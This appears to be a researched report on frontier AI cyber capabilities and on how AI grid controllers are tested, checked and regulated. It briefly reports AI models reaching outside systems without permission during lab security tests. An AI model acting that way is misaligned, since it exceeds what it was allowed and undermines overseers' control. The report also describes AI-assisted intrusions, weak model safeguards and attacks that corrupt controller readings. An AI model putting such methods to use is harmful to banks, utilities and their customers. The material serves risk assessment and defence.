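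In another respect, the tests may understate the danger, because an attacker willing to spend more on computing power than AISI did might get further. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two simulations, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the computing power for an attempt was multiplied by a given factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off.

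AISI also measures progress with shorter, separate tasks. It estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that the test could no longer measure their limit.

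### How soon others catch up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its customers and withdraw the model. It loses that control if it releases the model's weights, because anyone can then download, modify and run the model privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

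Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that same month, took over the company network in AISI's test in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. CAISI reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 was much weaker at turning known software flaws into working attacks. On a test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best models did so for about 20.

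Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. A full-length attempt on the company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if failures were mostly random, but not if the model always got stuck at the same step. V4-Pro also did not get as far as the other models.

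### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic did not at first release Mythos Preview to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology and security companies, financial institutions and governments so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use them. OpenAI started a similar programme called Daybreak. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, reviewed the results in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Data from real use were limited, but the evidence consistently indicated that such models find large numbers of flaws, many of them serious, including some that had gone unnoticed in major systems for years.

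Fixing the flaws has been much slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) covers a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent had a fix. The true share may be higher if maintainers fixed some flaws without anyone updating the list, but finding a flaw clearly no longer takes most of the time.

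A patch, an update that fixes a flaw, protects only the machines that install it. It can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. The ESRB reports that AI has cut the time needed to turn such a finding into a working attack from days or weeks to minutes or hours.

This is especially difficult for utilities, which may have to stop a pump or generator to update its controller. The makers of some old controllers no longer issue updates. If a plant installs patches only during shutdowns six months apart, it installs a new patch three months after release on average. The 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up therefore leave time for only about one round of updates. Small utilities are the least able to patch faster. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs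 the security company iCounter, describes a typical American water utility with one IT worker responsible for everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers.

### The South Korean banks

On October 7, 2026, CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used AI to break into several South Korean financial institutions since late September. At least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local media, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), but CrowdStrike could not confirm how many organisations this attacker had reached. It judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, and did not link the attacks to any known group. China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing of the matter and opposed all cyber-attacks.

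CrowdStrike found unusually direct evidence of AI's role on servers that the attacker had left open. The servers held records of AI sessions, settings files and written instructions for a language model. The main tool was ARTEX, a free AI agent for testing network security, which needs a separate language model to run. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into particular services.

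The attacker mainly used DeepSeek's v4.1-flash, although headlines emphasised Anthropic's Claude. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, partly with models from other companies. The requests to Claude described in press reports were mostly about where to sell stolen Korean data, so it is unclear how much of the break-in Claude carried out. Access to DeepSeek's model was not restricted, so keeping models like Mythos Preview from the public would probably not have prevented the attacks.

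The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacks reached one bank's loan-inquiry service for brokers and another's mobile work system for staff. Shinhan Bank reported a breach of about 25,000 customers' personal data, Yegaram Savings Bank a breach affecting 40,000 people, and Kookmin Bank a leak of 119 customers' data. Accounts of the attacks do not mention any interruption to payments or withdrawals. South Korea's financial regulator warned customers to expect scams, since stolen loan details can make a fraudulent call more convincing.

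CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said the case shows how one person with AI can attack many targets in a very short time, according to TRT Haber's *Güney Kore bankalarına yönelik siber saldırılarda yapay zeka ajanı kullanıldı*, a Turkish news report. That is plausible, but there is no comparison with how long the same person would have taken without AI.

### Water and energy operators

Between December 2025 and February 2026, intruders got deep into the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico, then tried to reach the systems that control its operations. They failed, and the industrial security company Dragos found no evidence that they had compromised those systems.

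Dragos examined 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026) reports that Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's models analysed the data collected. OpenAI confirmed part of this account, saying that someone had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, and that it had banned the accounts involved.

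The AI mainly helped the intruders by speeding up their work and drawing their attention to control systems, but it did not invent any new way to attack those systems. Dragos believes that the intruders had not set out to attack industrial equipment. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude independently identified a system connected to the utility's operations as a potentially critical target. Intruders who would once have stolen only office files might now also try the control system because an AI has pointed it out.

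The evidence on energy companies is less specific. On August 19, 2026, five US agencies, including the FBI and the Department of Energy, warned that unnamed attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers, small computers that run machinery in energy, water and other sectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that the agencies thought the attackers were probably gathering information for later attacks. The warning describes disruption and damaged equipment as possible consequences, but news accounts of it do not identify any power company that lost service. In the 2025 attack on Poland's wind and solar farms, investigators suspected AI-written code only at a manufacturing company that was also hit.

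AI models have also reached outside systems without permission during security tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

### One flaw, many firms

Banks usually recover from attacks on their own systems without harming other banks. The danger to the financial system is greater when many banks run the same software, because attackers can then use one working attack on all of them.

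The faster attackers develop an attack after a patch is published, the more systems are still exposed to it. Suppose 200 banks use the same program, its maker publishes a patch, and each day a tenth of the banks that still need the patch install it. If attackers need 14 days to develop an attack, about 46 banks are still exposed when it is ready, compared with 180 if they need only one day.

Banks test patches before installing them because some break things, and this limits how fast they can patch. Suppose one patch in 500 would cause an outage and testing catches nine out of ten of those. A bank that installs 100 urgent patches a year can expect an outage every five years without testing and every 50 years with it. If AI raises the number of urgent patches to 500 a year, a bank that skips testing can expect an outage every year. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) describes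 this choice between staying exposed while patches are tested and risking outages by installing them sooner.

A bad patch can also reach every user at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Software makers can limit this risk by testing a patch on a few customers first. But the remaining customers stay exposed in the meantime, and the early release may help attackers find the flaw it fixes.

An attack that destroys financial data could be worse than an outage, in which customers can't reach their money but the bank still has a record of their balances. Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of possible emergencies, includes a scenario in which an attack on financial infrastructure overwrites the data on its hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and people might rush to withdraw their money because they no longer trusted the recorded balances.

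### What the official assessments expect

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter dated August 28 that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He was particularly concerned about the financial system's reliance on a few suppliers. He asked firms to prepare for disruption at many institutions at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from empty machines, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports.

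The FSB's press release (2026) supports the reading that cyber risk is the most immediate concern about frontier AI. The Record presents it more broadly, as the most immediate concern facing the global financial system. In the same release, the FSB warns separately about borrowing by investors, high asset prices and fragile government debt markets.

In July, the ESRB said it expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the long run. Its board had already raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

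The argument that AI gives attackers an early advantage rests mostly on organisational differences. A criminal can use a new model on the day it becomes available, and loses little if an attack fails. A bank has to keep its services running, test every change, wait for suppliers to issue patches and work around old systems that were not designed to be secure. Small banks also have to pay for many of the same tools and specialists as large ones. The ESRB expects defenders to benefit gradually over the next few years.

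The ESRB's assessment is a reasoned judgement rather than a measurement. The main test result it cites comes from AISI's company network, which has no defenders. The ESRB warns that AI models can carry out "full-scale" attacks autonomously, but explains in its longer report that not every part of the attack is autonomous. It gives little evidence that defenders will have the long-term advantage, beyond observing that earlier technological shifts eventually favoured them.

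The two bodies also emphasise different remedies. In his letter, Bailey complains that many countries have no protocols for managing the release of advanced models, and asks governments to support safe release. The ESRB is more worried that European institutions won't get the models at all. Glasswing began mostly with American institutions and later expanded to some EU countries, but by July Anthropic had suspended access, citing US export controls. Tight control of a model keeps it from criminals, but also from some of the banks they attack. Both bodies could get what they want if governments agreed on which defenders to trust, but a list drawn up in one country may leave out banks in another.

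### The case for the defenders

Defenders have some advantages, because they can examine their own systems with full access and without having to hide. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the settings of a test copy of its own research platform. Staff found and fixed several problems. The exercise was small and AISI has unusual expertise, but the work was on a real system, whereas AISI's attack tests used simulated ones.

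A software maker can also fix a flaw for every customer with one patch. How much this helps depends on how many flaws the software has. Suppose that defenders find and fix 100 flaws in a program, and that attackers are equally likely to find any of the original ones. If the program started with 120 flaws, there is an 83 per cent chance that defenders have already fixed the next one attackers find. If it started with 10,000, the chance is 1 per cent. Nobody knows which case better describes the software that banks and utilities use, and AI-written code may be adding new flaws as fast as AI finds old ones.

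Around the time of Bailey's letter, companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but The Record reported that nobody had yet seen widespread use of the newly disclosed flaws in attacks. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* cites VulnCheck figures showing that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. In the same figures, the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, which means the number they exploit also about doubled.

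The Monterrey attack is also encouraging, because compromising the office network did not give the intruders control of the water system. Dragos recommends familiar protections, such as separating office and control networks, requiring strong logins and watching for unusual traffic. These can protect a controller even before it is patched, so a utility with old equipment does not have to rely on updating it before attackers exploit it.

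## Testing and limiting AI in grid control

The simplest way to assess an AI controller is to run it many times and count the failures. If a controller has a failure rate of p, the probability that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, so collecting this evidence on a live grid would take more than 28 years, and the controller could still fail as often as once every nine or ten years.

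Simulation is much faster, but the trials have to resemble the conditions that matter. Suppose a controller always fails when two particular lines are out together, which happens in one five-minute period in 100,000. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen periods has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. Engineers can test unusual cases on purpose, but only the ones they think of. They must also repeat the trials whenever they retrain the controller, because the earlier trials were of different software. Instructions in a prompt and penalties in training are not enough to keep the AI within limits because, as Dai and colleagues point out, neither is enforceable.

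### Proving a worst case

Formal verification mathematically proves that a property holds for every input in a chosen range, including inputs nobody has tested. For a neural network that sets power flows, the property might be that a line's flow stays below its limit for every combination of demand in the range.

A network with two units shows how such a proof works. One unit outputs the amount by which demand exceeds the forecast, the other outputs the amount by which demand falls short, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the verifier must prove that the sum never exceeds 150 megawatts. If demand can differ from the forecast by up to 100 megawatts either way, each output is between 0 and 100, so bounding the units separately only proves that the sum is at most 200. But if the verifier splits the range into demand above the forecast and demand below it,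 one unit is always zero in each half, so the sum can't exceed 100.

The verifier α,β-CROWN follows the same approach but encloses each unit's output between sloping lines, which usually gives tighter bounds than simple ranges. It can process tens of thousands of sub-ranges at once on a graphics chip, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) adapted the verifier to grid problems and found it more than 100 times as fast as a standard optimisation program.

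Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used the verifier on neural networks that look for the cheapest way to run a grid's generators within its limits. The fastest of these networks gave an answer up to 60,000 times sooner than conventional software. Each had three hidden layers, the layers of units between input and output. The proofs covered all loads between 60 and 100 per cent of their nominal values. The team trained some networks normally and others with a penalty on the worst case that the verifier could not rule out. The table shows how far voltage could go outside its allowed range, as a percentage of normal voltage:

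| Connection points in the grid | Units per layer | Worst found in 5,000 tests, with penalty | Proven limit, with penalty | Proven limit, normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 0% | 13% | 344% |
| 118 | 100 | 2% | 38% | 132% |
| 300 | 150 | 8% | 37% | 273% |
| 793 | 250 | 5% | 35% | 5,300% |

The true worst case is between the test result and the proven limit, so on the largest grid it is between 5 and 35 per cent. The figure of 5,300 per cent is so high mostly because the calculation was loose. The team stopped the searches after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones, and more time might have tightened the limits.

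A proven limit can be too weak to be useful. A voltage 35 per cent outside its range could destroy equipment, and Giraud and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be lowered before utilities can use such networks widely. Their best result was on the 57-point grid, where they proved that the network's solutions would never overload a line.

Even that proof covers only the grid as modelled in the equations. It does not apply if demand rises above the tested range or a line in the model is out of service. It also covers the voltages that the network predicts, which may not match the real ones. On the largest grid, the loads implied by those predictions matched the actual loads at individual points to only about 85 per cent on average. The penalty for worst cases had lowered this match from about 90 per cent. Late or false load readings cause a similar problem, because the solution may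 be safe for the reported loads but not for the real ones.

### Simulating an action before allowing it

Checking one proposed action is much easier than proving something about all possible actions. Software can try the action on a simulated copy of the grid and block it if the result breaks a limit.

Take the three lines that supply a city, each rated for 100 megawatts and now carrying 60. A transformer that feeds one of the lines is slightly overloaded, and an AI tool proposes opening that line. The checks might go as follows:

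1. **Data.** The readings are less than a minute old, and the model has all three lines in service, so the check can proceed.
2. **Thermal limits.** The other two lines would carry 90 megawatts each, which is below their rating.
3. **Voltage.** A full alternating-current simulation gives 96 per cent of normal voltage in the city, above the minimum of 95.
4. **N-1 rule.** If one of the two remaining lines then tripped, the other would have to carry 180 megawatts. The software rejects the action.

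The AI tool then proposes keeping all three lines in service and generating another 30 megawatts inside the city. This plan passes because each line would carry 50 megawatts, or 75 if one were lost, and the transformer's load would fall too.

If the model and data are correct, the checks guarantee that the grid will be within its limits just after the action and after any one further loss. Under the N-1 rule, the three lines can bring in 200 megawatts, and the accepted plan uses 150. But the plan would break the rule if faulty meters, or the false data injection described earlier, hid a true flow of 210. It would also do so if one line was already out for maintenance and nobody had updated the model, because the other two could safely bring in only 100. If demand grew by 5 megawatts a minute, the approval would be out of date after ten minutes. Engineers can allow for such errors by using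 only 90 per cent of each line's rating, which covers a true flow up to 11 per cent above the reading, but the software will then reject some useful actions.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a simpler check with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The check simulated one step ahead and looked only at line loads. In 20 runs on a 14-point test grid, Malik forced a line out of service and recorded these averages:

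| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line load, as a share of its limit | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with the check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with the check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

In the two-level version, a learned program chooses a general switching goal and fixed software carries it out. The check helped, but lines still reached 114 per cent of their limit with the ordinary controller. This is probably because the check can only reject actions, and after an outage every available action, including doing nothing, can leave a line overloaded.

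On a larger test grid with 118 points, the learned controller survived every step without any check. Its highest line load was 88 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the full system, so the added protection made almost no difference. Malik's paper is also inconsistent about what happens after an action is rejected. The main text describes a search for a similar safe action, while according to the appendix the software does nothing. These results are better evidence that the method can work than of how much it helps.

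Other learned controllers have also failed under forced outages. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on a 14-point grid in which learned agents tried to keep the grid running while a simulated opponent disconnected lines. None of the agents completed a run, and on average they lasted about 5 per cent of the steps.

### Keeping a controller inside a safe region

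Switching decisions come minutes apart, so there is time to simulate each one. A controller that adjusts batteries many times a second needs a faster rule, such as a control barrier function. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. They then require that:

rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

Here a is a positive constant. The rule lets the system approach the edge, but more and more slowly, and stops it at the edge.

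Suppose frequency must stay above 49.5 hertz and a is 0.5 per second. Then h is the frequency minus 49.5. At 49.8 hertz, frequency may fall by up to 0.15 hertz a second, and at 49.6 hertz by only 0.05. On the earlier low-inertia grid, which stores 90,000 megawatt-seconds, these rates correspond to power shortfalls of 540 and 180 megawatts. If the AI's commands to the batteries would leave a larger shortfall, a filter raises the batteries' output just enough to meet the rule.

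A system that starts inside the safe region stays there as long as it follows this rule. But following it may be physically impossible. If the grid loses 1,500 megawatts when frequency is at 49.8 hertz, the batteries must supply at least 960 megawatts immediately. If they can supply only 800, the guarantee fails whatever the software does. The guarantee can also fail if the filter uses an outdated model of the grid. If the grid really stores half as much energy as in the model, the permitted shortfall of 540 megawatts makes frequency fall at 0.3 hertz a second, twice the limit.

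Constrained learning puts the limits into training instead. A common method subtracts a penalty from the controller's score for each violation and raises that penalty until the average number of violations falls below a target. This controls only the average under training conditions, so a controller allowed one violation per 1,000 hours could meet the target and still have many of its violations during a single storm.

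Other training methods accept only controllers that meet a mathematical condition for stability, typically that some measure of the distance from balance keeps shrinking. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) combines such a condition with learning from examples to control small local grids. This guarantee is stronger than good average performance, but it depends on the equations used to derive it.

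### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can also let the AI control the grid during normal conditions and switch to simpler, verified software when the grid gets near a limit. For a battery, the simpler controller might be a fixed formula that raises output in proportion to the drop in frequency. Engineers then have to prove only that the formula works and that the handover happens in time, so they can treat the AI as a black box.

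*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers power systems, says the first step is to define the conditions in which the AI may operate. The system must then detect when it has left those conditions and switch to a safe fallback. The survey found that few designs properly combine formal proofs with monitoring during operation. Dai and colleagues add that operators should decide beforehand which signal triggers the switch, what happens next and who takes charge.

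The handover must start early enough for the fallback to act before frequency reaches its limit. Suppose the fallback needs half a second to act, and frequency is falling at 0.42 hertz per second after a large loss on the low-inertia grid. Frequency drops by 0.21 hertz in that time, so the handover must begin above 49.71 hertz to protect a limit of 49.5 hertz. Britain's operator treats frequencies down to 49.8 hertz as normal, which leaves only the narrow band between 49.71 and 49.8 hertz for the trigger. On the very large grid in the earlier example, frequency would drop by only about 0.015 hertz in the same half second.

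The fallback also takes over equipment in whatever state the AI left it. If the AI has just sold all of a battery's energy, even a perfect formula can't raise the battery's output. The safe conditions must therefore include a minimum charge that the AI may not use. Simultaneous handovers are another risk. If a supplier's AI fails and 100,000 home batteries each change their output by 5 kilowatts at once, the grid gains or loses 500 megawatts. Staggering the handovers, like the start times of the car chargers, would reduce the shock but leave some batteries without a working controller for longer.

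### Tests with corrupted readings

All these methods depend on measurements, so researchers have tested what happens when someone alters the readings. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained an AI controller for a local network with 123 connection points and 20 solar systems. They simulated an attacker who knew exactly how the controller worked and could change its voltage readings by up to 10 per cent of normal voltage. Over 50 simulated days with one decision an hour, the attack increased the number of voltage violations from 650 to 5,437.

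Chung and Zhang then trained a new controller on readings altered in this way, and it had no violations under the same attack. It also scored slightly better than the original on unaltered readings. A third controller, trained against a weaker attack, had no violations under that attack but 257 under the stronger one. Training on altered data helps most if the designers anticipate the attack. Even under the attack they tested, 50 days without a violation is consistent, by the 3/n rule, with violations on up to 6 per cent of days.

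In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested an existing agent that relieves overloaded power lines. They used 35 simulated runs of up to four weeks on a 14-point grid. When readings were missing or contained random errors, the agent usually kept the grid running for more than 90 per cent as long as it did with correct data. This fell below 30 per cent when an attacker had learned when and how to alter the readings.

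The learned attacker changed only about 53 of every 1,000 decisions. The heaviest random errors changed about 34 and did far less damage, so timing probably mattered more than the number of mistakes. Tjhay and colleagues limited the subtle changes to 10 per cent because earlier research had found that state estimation could miss changes up to that size. But the attacker could also replace a reading with zero or a huge number, which a control room's ordinary data checks might catch.

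Neither study put a physical check between the AI and the grid. A check might have blocked some of the bad actions, but only if it used different measurements from the AI's. If the AI and the check read the same false value, the check can approve the action the attacker wants.

### TAIGR and other test programmes

In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory runs a programme called Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), which aims to find weaknesses in AI tools before utilities rely on them. The laboratory's August 2025 article *TAIGR* describes a first workshop with utilities, suppliers, regulators and researchers. Many of the suppliers and equipment makers said they had no systematic way to assess the risks of their own AI products.

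The workshop led to AMARANTH, a project funded by the Department of Energy on the safety and resilience of grid AI. TAIGR can use the laboratory's full-scale test grid, which runs at up to 138 kilovolts. Tests there can reveal problems that a simulation would leave out, such as slow communications or relays that do not behave as documented. But participation is voluntary, so suppliers with the weakest products may stay away. The article describes plans for test procedures but gives no results, and none appear to have been published since.

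The Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory introduced a separate online service, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, in April 2026. According to *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026), the service attacks models that users upload and estimates how likely each is to act unsafely or reveal confidential data. These estimates should make products easier to compare, but they do not show what a wrong output would do to a particular grid, because that also depends on the checks and equipment around the model.

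Some AI controllers have already run on real equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a voltage controller that went from simulation to laboratory tests with grid hardware, and then to demonstrations at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. Testing in stages limits the damage from early mistakes. However, two sites will have few severe disturbances in which to test the controller.

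### Operators as a safeguard

Like most AI tools in control rooms, the GridOptions software at the grid operator TenneT leaves decisions to people. It offers staff several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

Human approval can work only if there is time for it. Operators planning hours ahead can compare options and run their own simulations, but they could not have done either in the last 27 seconds of the Iberian blackout. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, by Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, points out that even decisions that allow more time are getting harder, because variable renewable output brings more frequent overloads, narrower safety margins and more information to follow.

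People may accept bad advice even when they have time to question it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if correcting them took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

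The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no bias in four. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on realistic tasks. This is encouraging for control rooms, but none of these studies measured how often grid operators accept a wrong recommendation.

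Experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI, as theory predicts, and the effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found no significant increase in overreliance under time pressure when people saw the AI's advice at the start. People overrelied on the AI less often when they always made their own choice first than when the order varied. But choosing first took longer than seeing the advice at the start, and an operator may not have that time in an emergency.

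Operators' checks on AI advice could become less reliable when they matter most. Suppose an AI tool gives bad advice once in 1,000 times and operators catch 90 per cent of these errors. One recommendation in 10,000 then leads to a bad action. If the tool is wrong once in 20 times during a severe storm and operators catch only half of the errors, one recommendation in 40 leads to a bad action. Bad data can worsen both rates at once, because the same false reading may mislead both the AI and the person checking it.

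Rare errors also give operators little practice at catching them. Someone who reviews a recommendation every five minutes sees 96 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 1,000 is wrong, they will see a wrong one about once in ten shifts, and may never have seen the kind that causes a blackout. Utilities could measure the catch rate by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator training. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to test AI tools from Amazon in its simulated control room and wants to avoid overwhelming operators with information, according to *PNNL and Amazon Partner to Advance AI Tools*. Tests there could compare how many inserted errors operators catch on a quiet day and during a simulated storm.

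## Standards and rules for AI in the electricity sector

Few laws require power companies to use the tests and safeguards described above. The rules for AI in this sector include binding laws, technical standards and guidance. Companies can be penalised for breaking binding laws. Technical standards describe how to design or test equipment, but companies must follow them only if a law or contract refers to them. Guidance is voluntary. NERC's alert on data centres falls between law and guidance, because grid companies had to answer it but did not have to follow it.

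Most of the binding rules were not written for AI and apply whatever software a company uses. In energy trading, for example, market manipulation is banned, and a company cannot defend itself by blaming its AI for the trades. FERC published its first compliance advice on AI in trading on November 19, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). The voluntary advice recommends that traders regularly audit AI-generated strategies and test them on past data.

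### The mandatory cyber rules in North America

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the cyber-security rules that FERC's staff use in audits. A company must first identify the computer systems that matter to the main grid and rank each as high, medium or low impact. A device counts if its failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. Most systems rank low, but the control centres of the largest grid operators rank high, and a centre that controls at least 1,500 megawatts of generation normally ranks medium or higher.

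The rank determines which other rules apply, so a mistake at this step carries through to the rest. *FERC emphasizes cyber impact rating compliance* (Beard, 2025) quotes a FERC audit report that calls identification and ranking "the foundation of the Reliability Standards". In March 2026 FERC approved a new definition of "control center", which it says should help companies identify the systems that need the most protection (FERC, 2026).

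The 15-minute test works better for software that controls equipment than for software that gives advice. The rules cover even a simple program if it can open a circuit breaker. They may not cover a model that forecasts the next day's demand, even though a serious underestimate could leave the grid short of reserves, because the shortage would come more than 15 minutes later.

For high-impact systems and many medium-impact ones, companies must train staff, check their backgrounds, authorise each person's access and remove it promptly when they leave. Companies must also control who can see sensitive information about these systems, such as network diagrams. According to Ampyx Cyber, FERC's 2026 audits linked AI tools to these access rules, with ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot given as examples.

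These rules fit people better than software. An AI agent can't undergo a criminal record check, and it may act through an employee's account. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* advises utilities to ask where an agent could inherit a user's privileges. If an engineer can read diagrams and change relay settings, an assistant connected to her account might be able to do both, even though she wanted it only for searches.

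### When a supplier changes the model

Another CIP standard, CIP-010, governs changes to systems. The version now in force requires a company to record five things for each high- or medium-impact system: its operating system or firmware, its commercial or open-source software, its custom software, its open network ports and its security patches. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), a draft that marks up the current text, shows that the company must authorise any change to these items, check that its security controls still work and update the record within 30 days. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change beforehand where technically feasible.

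Suppose a utility uses an AI assistant that runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier replaces the model. The assistant may now recommend a different way to relieve an overloaded line, but none of the five items on the utility's computers has changed, so nothing triggers a review. Ampyx Cyber points out that the utility's change process may never register such an update.

A new version of the standard will close only part of this gap. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved it in March along with ten others. Companies will no longer have to keep the fixed list, but they must authorise any change that alters the behaviour of cyber-security controls such as logins, network barriers and malware protection. The new standards take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), though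 companies may adopt them earlier.

Under the new version, a supplier's update should trigger a review if it opens a path through the utility's network barrier, but not if it only makes the advice worse, because advice about power lines is not a security control. The new version may also be looser than the current one for a model installed on the utility's own computers. At present, a new software version changes the record. From 2028, it will matter only if it could alter a security control, and the utility defines which changes qualify.

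The new standards also contain an exception for systems that cannot do what a rule requires. NERC's example is a sealed "black box" device with few settings, which could describe some equipment with built-in AI. NERC wanted each company to choose its own alternative protection without reporting it. FERC approved the exception but ordered NERC to write criteria for using it, require companies to report each use, and send the commission an anonymized annual summary.

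A utility can use its contract with a supplier to cover what CIP-010 leaves out. Ampyx Cyber lists changes that should lead a utility to reconsider its approval, including a new model version, wider permissions, a new data connection and the removal of a human approval step. For a new model version, the utility would keep the release notes, its own test results and its decision on whether to return to the old version. This works only if the supplier gives notice. A utility can require notice when it buys the product but may find it hard to add the requirement later.

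### The March 2026 rule for low-impact systems

Low-impact systems have far fewer requirements because losing one does little harm, but an attacker who controls many at once is more dangerous. Ten solar farms of 150 megawatts each might all rank low, but together they equal the 1,500-megawatt loss in the earlier calculations. In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved three new protections for such systems. Companies must authenticate remote users, protect those users' login details in transit and detect malicious communications into or out of these sites. The existing rule required detection only on suppliers' connections.

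Two members of the public objected that detecting an intruder is of little use without a duty to respond. FERC replied that companies must already have response plans for cyber incidents and that NERC is working on better guidance. This answers only part of the objection, because FERC set no deadline for acting on a suspicious signal. FERC also does not list a second login step among the new protections, although the lack of one helped attackers get into the Polish wind and solar farms.

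The rule should make it harder for an intruder to pose as a supplier whose AI manages many small plants. It doesn't cover the commands the genuine supplier's AI sends those plants after logging in.

### The EU's AI Act and electricity code

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law written specifically for AI. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. The Act's original text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

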